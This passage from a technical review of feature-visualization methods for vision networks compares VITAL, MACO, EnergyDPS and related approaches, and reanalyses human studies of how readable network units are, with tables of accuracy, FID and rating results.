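An image that satisfies the loss there gets the class that the references get on average, whatever it looks like to a person. The results for a tiger are consistent with this. ResNet-50 gave the photographs a probability of 0.8625 for "tiger" and 0.1363 for "tiger cat", and gave VITAL's image 0.8609 and 0.1382. DeepInversion's image scored 0.9984 for "tiger", so VITAL's is more typical. The same guarantee doesn't hold for a ViT, because its classifier uses only the CLS token and sorting does not record which token a value came from.

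The more informative test uses a CLIP ViT-B/32, which took no part in the optimization. It compares each image with the average embedding of 80 phrases per class, such as "a photo of a {label}". The photographs in this table are ones the visualized network had classified correctly.

| Top-1 accuracy of CLIP (%) | Photographs | VITAL | PII | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.11 | 66.62 | 17.53 | 12.87 | 6.73 |
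| ConvNeXt-Base | 65.66 | 63.53 | 1.97 | 7.20 | 2.77 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.64 | 58.70 | 11.00 | 9.33 | 4.87 |
| ViT-L/16 | 64.78 | 68.17 | 15.70 | 3.93 | 1.67 |
| ViT-L/32 | 65.83 | 55.97 | 38.47 | 17.53 | 10.30 |

VITAL leads clearly here, although PII reaches 38.47 percent on ViT-L/32. DeepInversion scored 29.90 percent on ResNet-50 and 10.00 percent on DenseNet121. On ViT-L/16, CLIP recognized VITAL's images more often than photographs. An image that combines the typical features of 50 photographs can be easier to classify than many single photographs, which often show the object partly hidden or from an odd angle, so this result does not mean that VITAL's images are more natural.

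ViT-L/32 remains the hardest network for VITAL. Görgün and colleagues report that some of its classes, such as scorpion and water snake, do not appear clearly. The large patch size may contribute. The model compresses the 3,072 colour values of a 32×32-pixel patch into a token of 1,024 numbers, so for any fixed grid position, at least two thirds of the directions in which a patch can change have no effect on the activations. The random shifts move the grid, which constrains some of these directions but probably not all.

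VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, including the pass over the references, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion. An image for a hidden unit takes two to three minutes.

### MACO's scores in two papers

MACO beat the Fourier method in every comparison of the 2023 evaluation and in most of the 2025 ones. In 2025, it lost to the Fourier method on the 90 hidden neurons, had lower accuracy on DenseNet121 (9.20 against 15.53 percent), and had a worse FID on ViT-L/32 (2,318.90 against 1,983.09).

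The second of these reversals depends on the network that supplies the activations for the FID, which measures the distance between the activations of two sets of images. Görgün and colleagues write that they used ResNet-50, but the values in their main table match a column in the supplement that uses the activations of the visualized network itself. The supplement gives both versions for ViT-L/32:

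| FID on ViT-L/32 images, by source of activations | VITAL | PII | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 | 147.33 | 293.02 | 2,318.90 | 1,983.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 174.31 | 270.20 | 280.77 | 331.86 |

With ResNet-50's activations, MACO beats the Fourier method, and VITAL's advantage over MACO falls from a factor of about 16 to 1.6. The first row favours VITAL by design, because VITAL's loss matches activations in the same network. On DenseNet121, however, MACO has a worse FID than the Fourier method with either source of activations.

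FID also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all of them by 10 multiplies the FID by 100, because both of its terms scale with the square of the activations. VITAL's images score 0.27 with DenseNet121's activations and 147.33 with ViT-L/32's, but this doesn't mean they are hundreds of times less natural in the second case.

MACO's FIDs from the two papers, 312.66 on a ResNetV2 in the first and 360.74 on a ResNet-50 in the second, cannot be compared. Fel and colleagues computed the activations with Inception v3 on 500 images cropped to 299 pixels. The 2025 evaluation used other networks, three images per class and a size of 224 pixels. Five hundred images are also too few to estimate the covariance of some 2,000 activations well, which tends to inflate the FID.

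The recognition rates are harder to reconcile. In 2023, six other classifiers each recognized between 82 and 97 percent of the images MACO made from a ResNetV2. In 2025, a ResNet-50 recognized only 29.43 percent of the images made from itself. The optimizer (Adam instead of NAdam) and the exact networks also differed. The smaller image may have lowered the rate too, since MACO optimizes crops of about a quarter of the image. If that means a quarter of the side length, the crops are 56 pixels wide, and everything appears about four times smaller when the network receives the whole image than it did during optimization. Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at 1,024 pixels as well and found the results easier to read, but accuracy on ResNet-50 fell to 2.10 percent. Automatic scores can therefore fall while the images become easier for people to read, and a low score for MACO does not show that its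 images are useless to people.

### Two studies with people

Görgün and colleagues ran a three-part study with 58 volunteers. In the first part, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well images matched a class name. In the second, they rated how well images for a hidden neuron matched photographs that strongly activate it. In the third, they described an image in their own words, and the researchers used a text encoder to measure how close the description was to the class name.

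VITAL did best in all three parts. In the first two, it received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the third, its median similarity to the class name was more than 0.2 higher. The third result is the most convincing, since participants had no hint of the answer and each saw only one method's image for a given class. The second part is nearly circular, because VITAL's images for hidden units imitate the crops that activate the unit most, and participants judged the images by their resemblance to such crops.

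In a second study, 42 participants did the task from the MACO study, predicting which of two partly covered photographs activates a unit more. The units were four classes and nine hidden neurons of ResNet-50.

| Correct answers (%) | VITAL | DeepInversion | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class logits | 100 | 100 | 92.86 | 90.48 |
| Hidden neurons | 95.24 | – | 88.89 | 87.30 |

The differences are small in absolute terms. For the classes, the percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would make VITAL's lead over MACO three answers. A difference at least this large would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. For the hidden neurons, the percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, with 120 correct for VITAL and 112 for MACO. A simple comparison of these proportions gives a p-value of about .06, even when every answer is treated as independent,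 although each person gave several. Accuracy was high for every method, but the reported results include no control group without visualizations, and people in the MACO study's pilot did well even without visualizations.

### The unit or the references?

The most serious objection is that VITAL uses photographs of the class it is supposed to visualize. If the references for "goldfish" are 50 photographs of goldfish, a picture of a goldfish is not surprising and may reveal little about the goldfish logit. These photographs give VITAL the same kind of advantage as the generative models that Fel and colleagues excluded from their comparison, and the advantage is specific to the class.

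For classes, the objection is stronger than the published discussion suggests. VITAL compares activations only in layers before the unit and uses the label only to choose the reference images, so its default loss does not include the logit. Replacing the weights of a ResNet-50's final layer with random numbers would therefore not change the goldfish that VITAL produces. The image shows what the network's representations of goldfish photographs have in common in the earlier layers, but not which of those properties the classifier uses.

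Relevance weighting makes the visualization depend on the logit again. When Görgün and colleagues applied it to "agaric", a type of mushroom, the image showed only the cap and the colour of the spore print, not the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between readability for people and faithfulness to the model's reasoning, and chose the unweighted version for their class images. The high scores in the tables above are therefore for the less faithful version.

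Their appendix contains several tests on the references, all with ResNet-50. They varied the number of photographs from 5 to 100:

| References per class | Accuracy of ResNet-50 (%) | Accuracy of CLIP (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.47 | 57.60 | 40.30 |
| 10 | 99.83 | 62.37 | 48.94 |
| 20 | 99.87 | 62.90 | 54.45 |
| 50 | 99.90 | 66.62 | 58.79 |
| 100 | 99.77 | 65.67 | 59.28 |

VITAL concludes that its method is robust and levels off at about 50 references. CLIP's accuracy supports this, but the FID gets worse as references are added, probably because averaging more photographs makes the generated images for a class more alike, while real photographs vary.

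Taking the references from the test set instead of the training set lowered CLIP's accuracy only from 66.62 to 61.63 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, CLIP recognized 78.30 percent of VITAL's images and 85.47 percent of the photographs. These tests show that VITAL does not depend on one particular collection of photographs, although the references always showed the right class.

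The corruption test addresses the objection more directly. Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and 20 images from other classes to the references. ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 99.8 percent, while CLIP's fell to 61.03, 56.20 and 47.30 percent. They emphasize that VITAL still did far better than older methods. But the network and the target class were the same in all three runs, so the images changed only because the references did. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that references chosen without regard to the class or the unit gave incoherent images. On balance, both results support the objection.

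The same problem affects units that respond to several unrelated things. Görgün and colleagues cluster a channel's top crops and make one VITAL image per cluster. For a ResNet-50 channel that responds to burritos and to dogs' bodies, VITAL gives a clear picture of each, while MACO gives a single confusing one. But the clustering separates burritos from dogs before the optimization starts, so a reader could learn the same thing by looking at the clusters of crops.

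VITAL could still add something to the top crops because, with relevance weighting, it can show the ear without the grass. It is unknown whether this helps, because neither study had a group that saw only the crops. A good test would use units whose top crops share a misleading background and ask people to predict the units' responses to the ear and the background separately.

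## Visualizing sparse autoencoder features of DINOv3 with a diffusion model

VITAL makes its visualizations realistic by using photographs that already activate the unit. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues proposed EnergyDPS, which instead uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned what photographs generally look like. The activation of a sparse feature steers the generator, so the method needs no reference images. They also argue that searching for a single best image tends to return an unrepresentative one, even with a perfect optimizer.

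### The peak of a distribution and its typical members

Ordinary activation maximization looks for the image with the highest value of s(x) − λR(x), where s is the unit's activation and R is the penalty. The same image also maximizes

```
π(x) ∝ exp( s(x) − λ R(x) )
```

because the exponential function preserves order. One can read π as a probability density over images, which is high for images that activate the unit and have a low penalty. Activation maximization returns the peak of this density, and an image drawn at random from π may look nothing like the peak.

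A Gaussian distribution shows how much the image with the highest density can differ from a typical one. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where 0 stands for mid-grey. The density is highest for a flat grey image, where every number is 0, but a random draw looks like television static. Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values, is close to √150,528, or about 388, and varies by less than 1 from draw to draw. Each image with that norm has a much lower density than the grey one, but there are so many more of them that they hold nearly all the probability. By a bound that Zhou and colleagues prove, the chance of drawing an image with less than half the typical norm is below 1 in 10^9,000. They add that a slightly inaccurate optimizer doesn't solve the problem, because an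 image near the peak is still far from the typical ones.

The Gaussian example proves that a peak can be unrepresentative, but not that the peak for a given unit is. It also doesn't explain the usual failure, since the Gaussian's peak is smoother than its typical draws, while failed visualizations are noisier than photographs. The other half of the criticism fits the noise better, because the penalty stands in for the distribution of natural images through exp(−λR(x)), and a simple penalty such as total variation is a poor substitute. MACO avoids the specific mismatch in the Gaussian example because its fixed magnitudes give every image the contrast of an average photograph, but its images can still have atypical phases.

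### Tilting the distribution of natural images

Zhou and colleagues look for a whole distribution of images, q, instead of one image. It should reach an average activation of at least m and otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical:

```
minimize    KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )
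subject to  Σ q(x) s(x) ≥ m   and   Σ q(x) = 1
```

To solve this, attach a multiplier β to the activation constraint and a multiplier μ to the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero gives

```
log( q(x) / p(x) ) + 1 − β s(x) + μ = 0
```

and solving for q(x) gives

```
q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z,   Z = Σ p(x) · exp(β s(x))
```

Since the KL divergence is convex, this is the minimum. If natural images already reach the target m on average, β is 0 and q equals p. Otherwise, one can find β by bisection, because the average activation rises with β.

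Three images are enough to see the effect. With β = 0.5:

| Image | Natural probability p | Activation s | p · exp(0.5 s) | New probability q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 1.484 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.09 | 3 | 0.403 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.01 | 10 | 1.484 | 0.44 |

Activation maximization without a penalty would always return C. The tilted distribution returns C 44 times as often as p does, but it returns A as often as C because A is so common under p. The average activation is 1.27 under p and 5.2 under the tilted distribution. At β = 1, C would have a probability of about 0.98, so sampling with a large β is close to maximization.

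Choosing images by a cut-off does worse by this measure. Keeping only the images with an activation above 1 gives B a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.1. The average activation is then 3.7 and the KL divergence from p is 2.30, whereas the tilted distribution has a higher average activation (5.2) and a lower divergence (1.39). Zhou and colleagues prove that a tilted distribution never has a larger divergence from p than a cut-off distribution with the same average activation.

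One could apply the tilt directly to a dataset by drawing each photograph with probability proportional to exp(βs). But if only one of 100 photographs is of type C, that photograph would make up 44 percent of the draws. The main reason to use a generator instead is that it can produce new images of type C.

### Steering the generator with a feature

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. EnergyDPS adds one correction to each step:

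1. Start from an image of pure random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model predict the clean image hidden under the noise.
3. Run the predicted image through DINOv3 and read the feature's activation on it.
4. Compute the gradient of this activation with respect to the noisy image, which requires backpropagation through both DINOv3 and the diffusion model.
5. Take the usual denoising step, then move the result a little along the gradient, by an amount proportional to β.
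6. Return to step 2 until no noise is left.

The diffusion model learned from ImageNet without labels or text. The features come from a transcoder, a variant of the SAE. This transcoder takes each position of a layer and its neighbours as input, keeps the 64 strongest features there and reconstructs the activations from them. Zhou and colleagues trained it on a million ImageNet images until it explained 85 percent of the variance, so its features miss some of what the layer represents.

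The score s is 30 percent of a feature's highest value across the layer's 256 positions plus 70 percent of its average value over those positions. A feature with the value 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere scores about 3.03, and one with the value 10 everywhere scores 10. They report that this mixture helps suppress repetitive textures, but an image still scores higher when the feature fills the frame.

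EnergyDPS only approximates the tilted distribution. Suppose that halfway through a run, the noisy image could equally well become a photograph with a tennis ball or one without. The exact correction would weight both finished photographs by exp(βs). EnergyDPS instead measures s on a single predicted image, roughly the average of the two, which shows a faint ball that the feature may ignore. Zhou and colleagues prove that the exact version samples from the tilted distribution. They describe EnergyDPS as giving up exactness for generality, since the exact correction would require training another network for every feature and every β. They also switch off the guidance at any step where the activation exceeds a set cap, so the sampler stops favouring higher activations there, although the tilted distribution still favours them.

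Varying the guidance strength can show what a feature responds to at moderate activations. For one feature, weakly activating samples showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, mostly without a ball. Strongly activating samples always contained a clear tennis ball, on more varied backgrounds. This resembles the East Africa neuron in CLIP, whose medium and highest activations had different sources. However, the generator has more influence when the guidance is weak, so it may have added the courts. Measuring the feature on photographs of empty tennis courts would show whether it responds to them.

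### Searching over prompts

Some earlier methods also used a diffusion model but steered it through its text input. DiffExplainer (Pennisi et al., 2025) keeps the generator fixed and optimizes a few vectors that take the place of words after "photo of". It uses gradient ascent to find vectors whose generated images strongly activate the unit. DiffExplainer can therefore produce only images that the generator can generate from some prompt.

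Zhou and colleagues derive the cost of this restriction. Any distribution q that reaches the target activation satisfies

```
KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β)
```

where q_β is the tilted distribution. The last term is large if no prompt comes close to q_β. This probably matters little for a class logit, because the class has a name, and more for a feature that responds to a particular texture or curve. DEXTER, a related method that searches over real words, reached an activation of only 1.4 on a feature where the other methods reached about 15.

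The inequality assumes both methods start from the same natural distribution p, but they used different generators in the experiments. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on captioned images, and EnergyDPS used the ImageNet model. Part of any difference between their pictures may come from the generators.

### The comparison on 100 features

The main experiment covers 100 randomly chosen features. Zhou and colleagues tuned each method so that its images activated a feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet images that activate that feature most. Raters then saw a grid of four images for each feature and method, without being told the method. They described what the four images had in common and scored how clearly it showed, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear). QualiCLIP and NRQM estimate image quality automatically, and higher is better for both.

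| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Score from people | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Score from GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Score from Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Seconds per image | 48 | 217 | 96 |

All four people and both AI models scored EnergyDPS highest, but the size of its lead is less certain. The published human averages match only the first three people in the detailed results. With all four, the averages are 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for the third method. Most of the gap between EnergyDPS and MACO comes from one person, who gave EnergyDPS an average of 3.57 and MACO 1.02, almost the lowest possible. The other three gave EnergyDPS 2.65 on average and MACO 2.35, so without that person the gap falls from 0.86 to 0.30.

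It is also unclear whether the baseline was the original MACO. The appendix gives MACO a different full name, "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization", and describes it as optimizing pixels directly, whereas the original optimizes only phases. If the code followed this description, the experiment compared EnergyDPS with a weaker method. Matching the activations may also have made MACO's images worse. When Borowski and colleagues stopped an optimizer at natural activation levels, its images showed hardly any meaningful features.

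The raters judged whether four images shared a clear concept, not whether the feature responds to that concept. They saw no photographs that activate the feature and made no predictions about it. They also did not rate the top-activating photographs, which are the obvious alternative to generated images. Zhou and colleagues object that finding these photographs takes 4,252 seconds, because the search must cover all of ImageNet. But a single pass can record the activations of every feature, so for 100 features the search takes about 43 seconds per feature.

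### Which DINOv3?

Zhou and colleagues call their network "DINOv3 ResNeXt Large". The DINOv3 family includes ConvNeXt models but no ResNeXt, so they probably mean ConvNeXt-Large. ResNeXt and ConvNeXt are both convolutional designs.

The other details support this reading. The transcoder takes its input from layer 20 of "stage 2", which has 768 channels on a 16 by 16 grid. A ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches would produce the same shape from a 256-pixel image, but it has only 12 blocks and no stages. ConvNeXt-Large has a 27-block stage with 768 channels, which is stage 2 if one counts from zero. Layers 5 and 25, which Zhou and colleagues tested in an additional experiment, also fit within that stage.

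The experiments therefore include no vision transformer. The DINOv3 team distilled the ConvNeXt models from their 7-billion-parameter transformer, so the two may represent many of the same things. But ConvNeXt has no attention, and Zhu and Cangelosi suspected that attention made their ViT images diffuse. EnergyDPS doesn't require a convolutional network, because it needs only the gradient of an activation with respect to an image. The 32,000 features that Fel, Wang and colleagues extracted from the transformer DINOv2 Base would be a suitable test.

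### How much of the picture comes from the generator

Several of the additional experiments bear on how far a clear image reflects the generator instead of the feature.

In one of them, Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet generator with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which they take as a sign that a narrow generator distorts the explanations. But NRQM hardly changed (6.78 to 6.74), and both scores were still better than MACO's. A face generator is poorly suited to showing a feature that responds to mesh or candles, so its good scores suggest that these metrics mostly measure how clean a picture is, whether or not it shows the feature. The human scores matter more, and there are none for the face generator.

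Guiding the generator with a feature through EnergyDPS changes its images. For one feature, they compared 2,000 guided images with 2,000 unguided ones using the kernel inception distance (KID), which, like the FID, compares two sets of images through the activations of a classifier. Two unguided sets were 0.32 apart. The distance between guided and unguided images was 29.7 at an average activation of 6.17, and 64.66 at 16.17. But a large distance doesn't show that the images moved towards what the feature detects.

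The best control compares neurons with transcoder features under the same generator. Zhou and colleagues made EnergyDPS images for 100 random units of each kind, and GPT-5.4 scored them on the same scale. The neurons averaged 2.24 and the features 2.90, with 28 percent of neurons and 74 percent of features scoring above 2.5. If the generator alone made the pictures clear, the neurons should have scored about as well as the features. The result also supports choosing sparse features over neurons as targets, although it rests on one AI model's judgment.

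An experiment that steered the images toward a shark suggests the opposite. It added a second objective to the guidance, the similarity that CLIP computes between the image and a long description of a great white shark. As the weight on the description grew, the images changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. When a reference photograph replaced the description, the samples came to resemble that photograph at about the same activation. The paper presents both results as a warning against mixing other objectives into the visualization of a feature. But the results also mean that very different images can activate the feature about equally strongly, so in plain EnergyDPS the generator determines much of what the image shows.

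Together, the evidence suggests that the feature influences the concept the four images share, and that the generator supplies most of the setting, lighting and detail. One could separate these contributions better by making images of the same feature with two generators trained on different photographs. Whatever appears in both sets is more likely to come from the feature. Zhou and colleagues caution that a natural-image generator may miss evidence that the network uses but that doesn't look natural. MACO's fixed spectrum carries the same risk, but it is greater here because the generator constrains the images much more than the spectrum does.

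### Sparse features without a generator

Ordinary activation maximization also works on sparse features, at least in one simple case. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained autoencoders on the last layer before classification in a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, both fine-tuned on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Flovik then maximized the activation of the ResNet-18 feature most active on golf balls, with penalties on total variation and large pixel values, and with random shifts, rescaling and rotations. The image developed from noise to rounded shapes and then to objects with the dimpled texture of golf balls.

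This is the only optimized image that Flovik shows. For the ViT, Flovik instead uses heat maps over photographs to mark the regions that influence a feature. The maps correctly highlight a church and a spaniel, but they don't show whether activation maximization would give a readable image of these features.

The golf ball feature is also easy to visualize. The encoder is a linear map without a cut-off at zero, so the feature is a weighted sum of the network's final activations, like a class logit. Because it responds mainly to one class, its image should look much like the logit's. Features in middle layers are harder. Most SAEs also have a cut-off that makes their features exactly zero on most images. The gradient is zero there too, so optimization that starts from noise may have no gradient to follow. Maximizing the value before the cut-off avoids this problem.

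Flovik also tested whether the features matter to the network, which an image can't show. The test reduces each weight of the classification layer in proportion to how much the feature contributes to the activation that the weight multiplies. Suppressing the church feature this way lowered accuracy on churches to near zero in both networks and left other classes largely unaffected. Another feature responded to towers on both churches and old petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but barely affected churches, probably because the network has other ways to recognize a church.

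Flovik trained ten autoencoders that differed only in random initialization and data order, and each learned a different set of features. Suppressing a class still had nearly the same effect in all ten. An image of a feature therefore partly reflects the autoencoder it came from, and one should check whether a similar feature appears in a second autoencoder before concluding that the image shows something about the network itself.

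Optimized images are harder to use in larger models that combine vision and language, because a feature may respond to a picture, a word or both. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses transcoders on every feed-forward layer of the language model in Gemma 3 4B, with 48 active features per token. The researchers label a feature by collecting the image-text pairs that activate it most and looking for what they share. They also record how often the feature is active and at which tokens. They then alter chosen activations and check whether the model's answers change. They report that features responding to the same concept in both pictures and words appear only in the higher layers.

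This procedure takes less compute than activation maximization and never produces an unnatural image, but its labels are based only on each feature's strongest activations. Changing a feature's activation tests whether the feature affects the answer, but a wrong label can still pass this test if the effect happens to match it. For features that respond to images, optimizing an image while keeping the text fixed could provide a second check, though the result might depend on the text.

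## Human tests of how readable the units of larger models are

People may still learn little from clear pictures, such as the ones that raters preferred in the EnergyDPS comparison, about when a unit activates. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues designed a task that tests this by asking people to predict what a unit will do. Several later studies of vision models have reused or adapted the task.

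### The two-choice task

On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit, and on the other, nine that activate it as weakly as possible. These reference images are either optimized images or photographs. Two new photographs appear between them, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant picks the one that should activate the unit more and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Participants don't need to name a concept or know what a neural network is.

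Borowski and colleagues ran two experiments on GoogLeNet with 10 and 23 people.

| Experiment | Reference images | Accuracy with optimized images (%) | Accuracy with photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine strong, nine weak | 82 | 92 |
| 2 | Nine strong, nine weak | 72 | 91 |
| 2 | One strong | 64 | 73 |

Without reference images, people in the first experiment scored close to chance, so optimized images clearly helped. But photographs helped more in every condition, and people who saw them answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The score for optimized images fell by 10 points between the two experiments while the score for photographs hardly changed, which suggests that the score for optimized images depends more on the particular people and channels.

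Experts did no better than lay people. Participants scored only slightly higher on channels with hand-picked, readable images than on random channels, and the difference was not significant. This is some evidence against the idea that published galleries are appealing because of careful selection.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage over optimized images when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this design on the grounds that people mostly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good reason, but the task gives an optimized image no credit for revealing something that never appears in photographs.

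### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether optimized images isolate what causes an activation, as supporters of the method claim. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covering a different place. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. The user studies of MACO and VITAL later adapted this design.

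Four groups of 50 crowd workers each saw a different kind of reference image, and a fifth group of 50 saw none. The group that saw none got 60 percent right, and the group that saw optimized images got 67 percent (reported as 68 in the abstract). The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimized images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and each averaged 66 or 67 percent. The two lead researchers also did every trial themselves, with the same pattern of results.

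The 60 percent accuracy without any reference images shows how much of the task people can solve from the photograph alone, for instance by assuming that covering the main object matters most. Optimized images added only about 7 points. They had no advantage over reference photographs, as they should have had if they isolated causes better.

However, the square may have been too large for the experiment to detect a subtle advantage. It covers about 16 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel image and would often hide a dog's eyes together with most of its face. A person who knew that the channel responds only to eyes would then do no better than one who thought it responds to faces.

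### Nine models and no benefit from scale

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, which has 6.8 million parameters. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether larger models and datasets make units easier to understand. Larger models might have units that are easier to understand, because they can spread their concepts over more neurons.

The study compared nine models. Four were convolutional networks of different widths and depths (GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201), and two were newer designs, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B. Two more were CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B, trained on about 400 million captioned images instead of about a million labelled ones. The last was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The largest model, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million parameters.

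They drew 84 random units from each model and had 30 people judge each unit in the two-choice task. The workers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, including extra trials of varying difficulty. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. The experiment cost about $12,000.

With photographs as references, participants were about 80 percent accurate for every model. Most differences between models were not significant. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B did worse than it. The nine models' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but the more accurate models were not easier to understand.

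The study rules out a large benefit of scale more firmly than a small one. Zimmermann and colleagues chose to test 84 units per model so that they could detect a difference of 10 points, which they considered the smallest that matters in practice. Scores in their pilot had a standard deviation of about 15 points across units, so the measured difference between two models is uncertain by about 4 or 5 points in either direction.

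The models in the dataset comparison also differed in how they were trained, since the CLIP models learned from captions and their counterparts from class labels. Averages over whole models also hide differences between layers. In both CLIP models, units in later layers were much easier to understand than units in early layers, while the same architectures trained on ImageNet showed a far weaker trend. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on large datasets may make later layers more readable at the expense of early ones.

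### Optimized images for seven of the nine models

Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings tuned for GoogLeNet did not suit other networks, and that the best values could differ even between units in the same layer. So they ran each optimization for at least 2,500 steps and until the gradients stopped shrinking. For each unit, they also searched for the strongest diversity term (which makes the images in a set differ from one another) that still let every optimized image activate the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. Low activation therefore does not explain any weakness of these images.

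Photographs were more useful than optimized images in all seven convolutional networks. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had significantly higher scores with optimized images than every other model except GoogLeNet. This fits the finding by Geirhos and colleagues that optimized images stay closer to natural activations in robust networks. Across the seven networks, scores with optimized images seemed to fall as classification accuracy rose.

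This comparison leaves out the two transformers. The usual method gave no coherent images for their feed-forward neurons, and Zimmermann and colleagues rejected Ghiasi and colleagues' method because it adds large-scale noise to the image. They argue that this amounts to a random search for activating images, and report that the images became unintelligible when they removed or reduced the noise. The objection is debatable, since the gradient still directs each step and MACO also adds noise. Because of the omission, the largest human study of this kind contains no evidence on whether optimized images help people understand a vision transformer.

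### What the easy version leaves out

The standard task uses images from the extreme ends of a unit's activation range. In the 2023 study, the references came from the 180 ImageNet training photographs that activate a unit most, and the test images came from the next 20. These 200 photographs are about 0.016 percent of the 1.28 million in the training set.

Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version by choosing test images with less extreme activations, at the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, while keeping the references the same. Accuracy with photographs fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, a level that about 12,800 training photographs exceed. Accuracy with optimized images fell close to chance at that level, and they did not test these images at the 95th or 85th percentile.

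A possible defence is that medium activations come from a different concept, so the references would be irrelevant to them. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activation distributions had a single peak with smooth tails, not separate groups. This makes the defence less likely but doesn't exclude it, because two concepts can overlap in a distribution with one peak. The East Africa neuron in CLIP, for example, responded to different things at different strengths.

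A score near 50 percent can also hide partial understanding. Suppose a unit responds to ladders and to bicycles, but its optimized images show only ladders. People who learn about the ladders will get every ladder trial right and guess on the rest:

```
accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2
```

where k is the share of trials that their knowledge covers. If half of the strongly activating photographs contain ladders, the accuracy is 75 percent. If only a tenth of the test images at the 99th percentile do, it is 55 percent, although people know exactly as much as before. With 30 responses for a unit, the standard error is about 9 points, so one couldn't distinguish such a unit from one that people don't understand at all.

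If this happened often, people should be right more often when they feel confident, because they would recognize the ladders. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all models when the references were photographs, but for at most two models when they were optimized images. This is evidence against hidden understanding that people are aware of. They may still have understanding they are not aware of, since four of Borowski's participants trusted their first gut feeling more, and the researchers were often surprised that people had picked the right image.

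### Right answers by elimination

The task can also overstate how well participants understand a unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that a participant can choose correctly by ruling out the photograph that resembles the weakly activating images, without learning anything about what activates the unit.

They tested this on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, the ViT-B from the 2023 study. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still got 60.0 percent right for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, both significantly above the 50 percent expected by chance.

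| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with informative references (2023 study) | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |

The transformer improves on its baseline by more than the ResNet does, which reverses the original order. The reversal is uncertain, because the two improvements differ by only 3.4 points and each baseline has a margin of error of about 2 points. The control does establish that the baseline differs between models and is above 50 percent. Some of the 80 percent therefore comes from elimination, and small differences between models in the 2023 study are weak evidence about which model's units are more readable.

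### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

Testing whole networks with people is too expensive. At the 2023 rates, testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore introduced an automated score in 2024, the Machine Interpretability Score, which replaces the human judges with an image-similarity model called DreamSim.

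For a test image q and a set of references E, let s(q, E) be the average similarity between q and the images in E. With E₊ and E₋ as the strongly and weakly activating references, one computes

```
Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)
p    = sigmoid( (Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)) / 0.16 )
```

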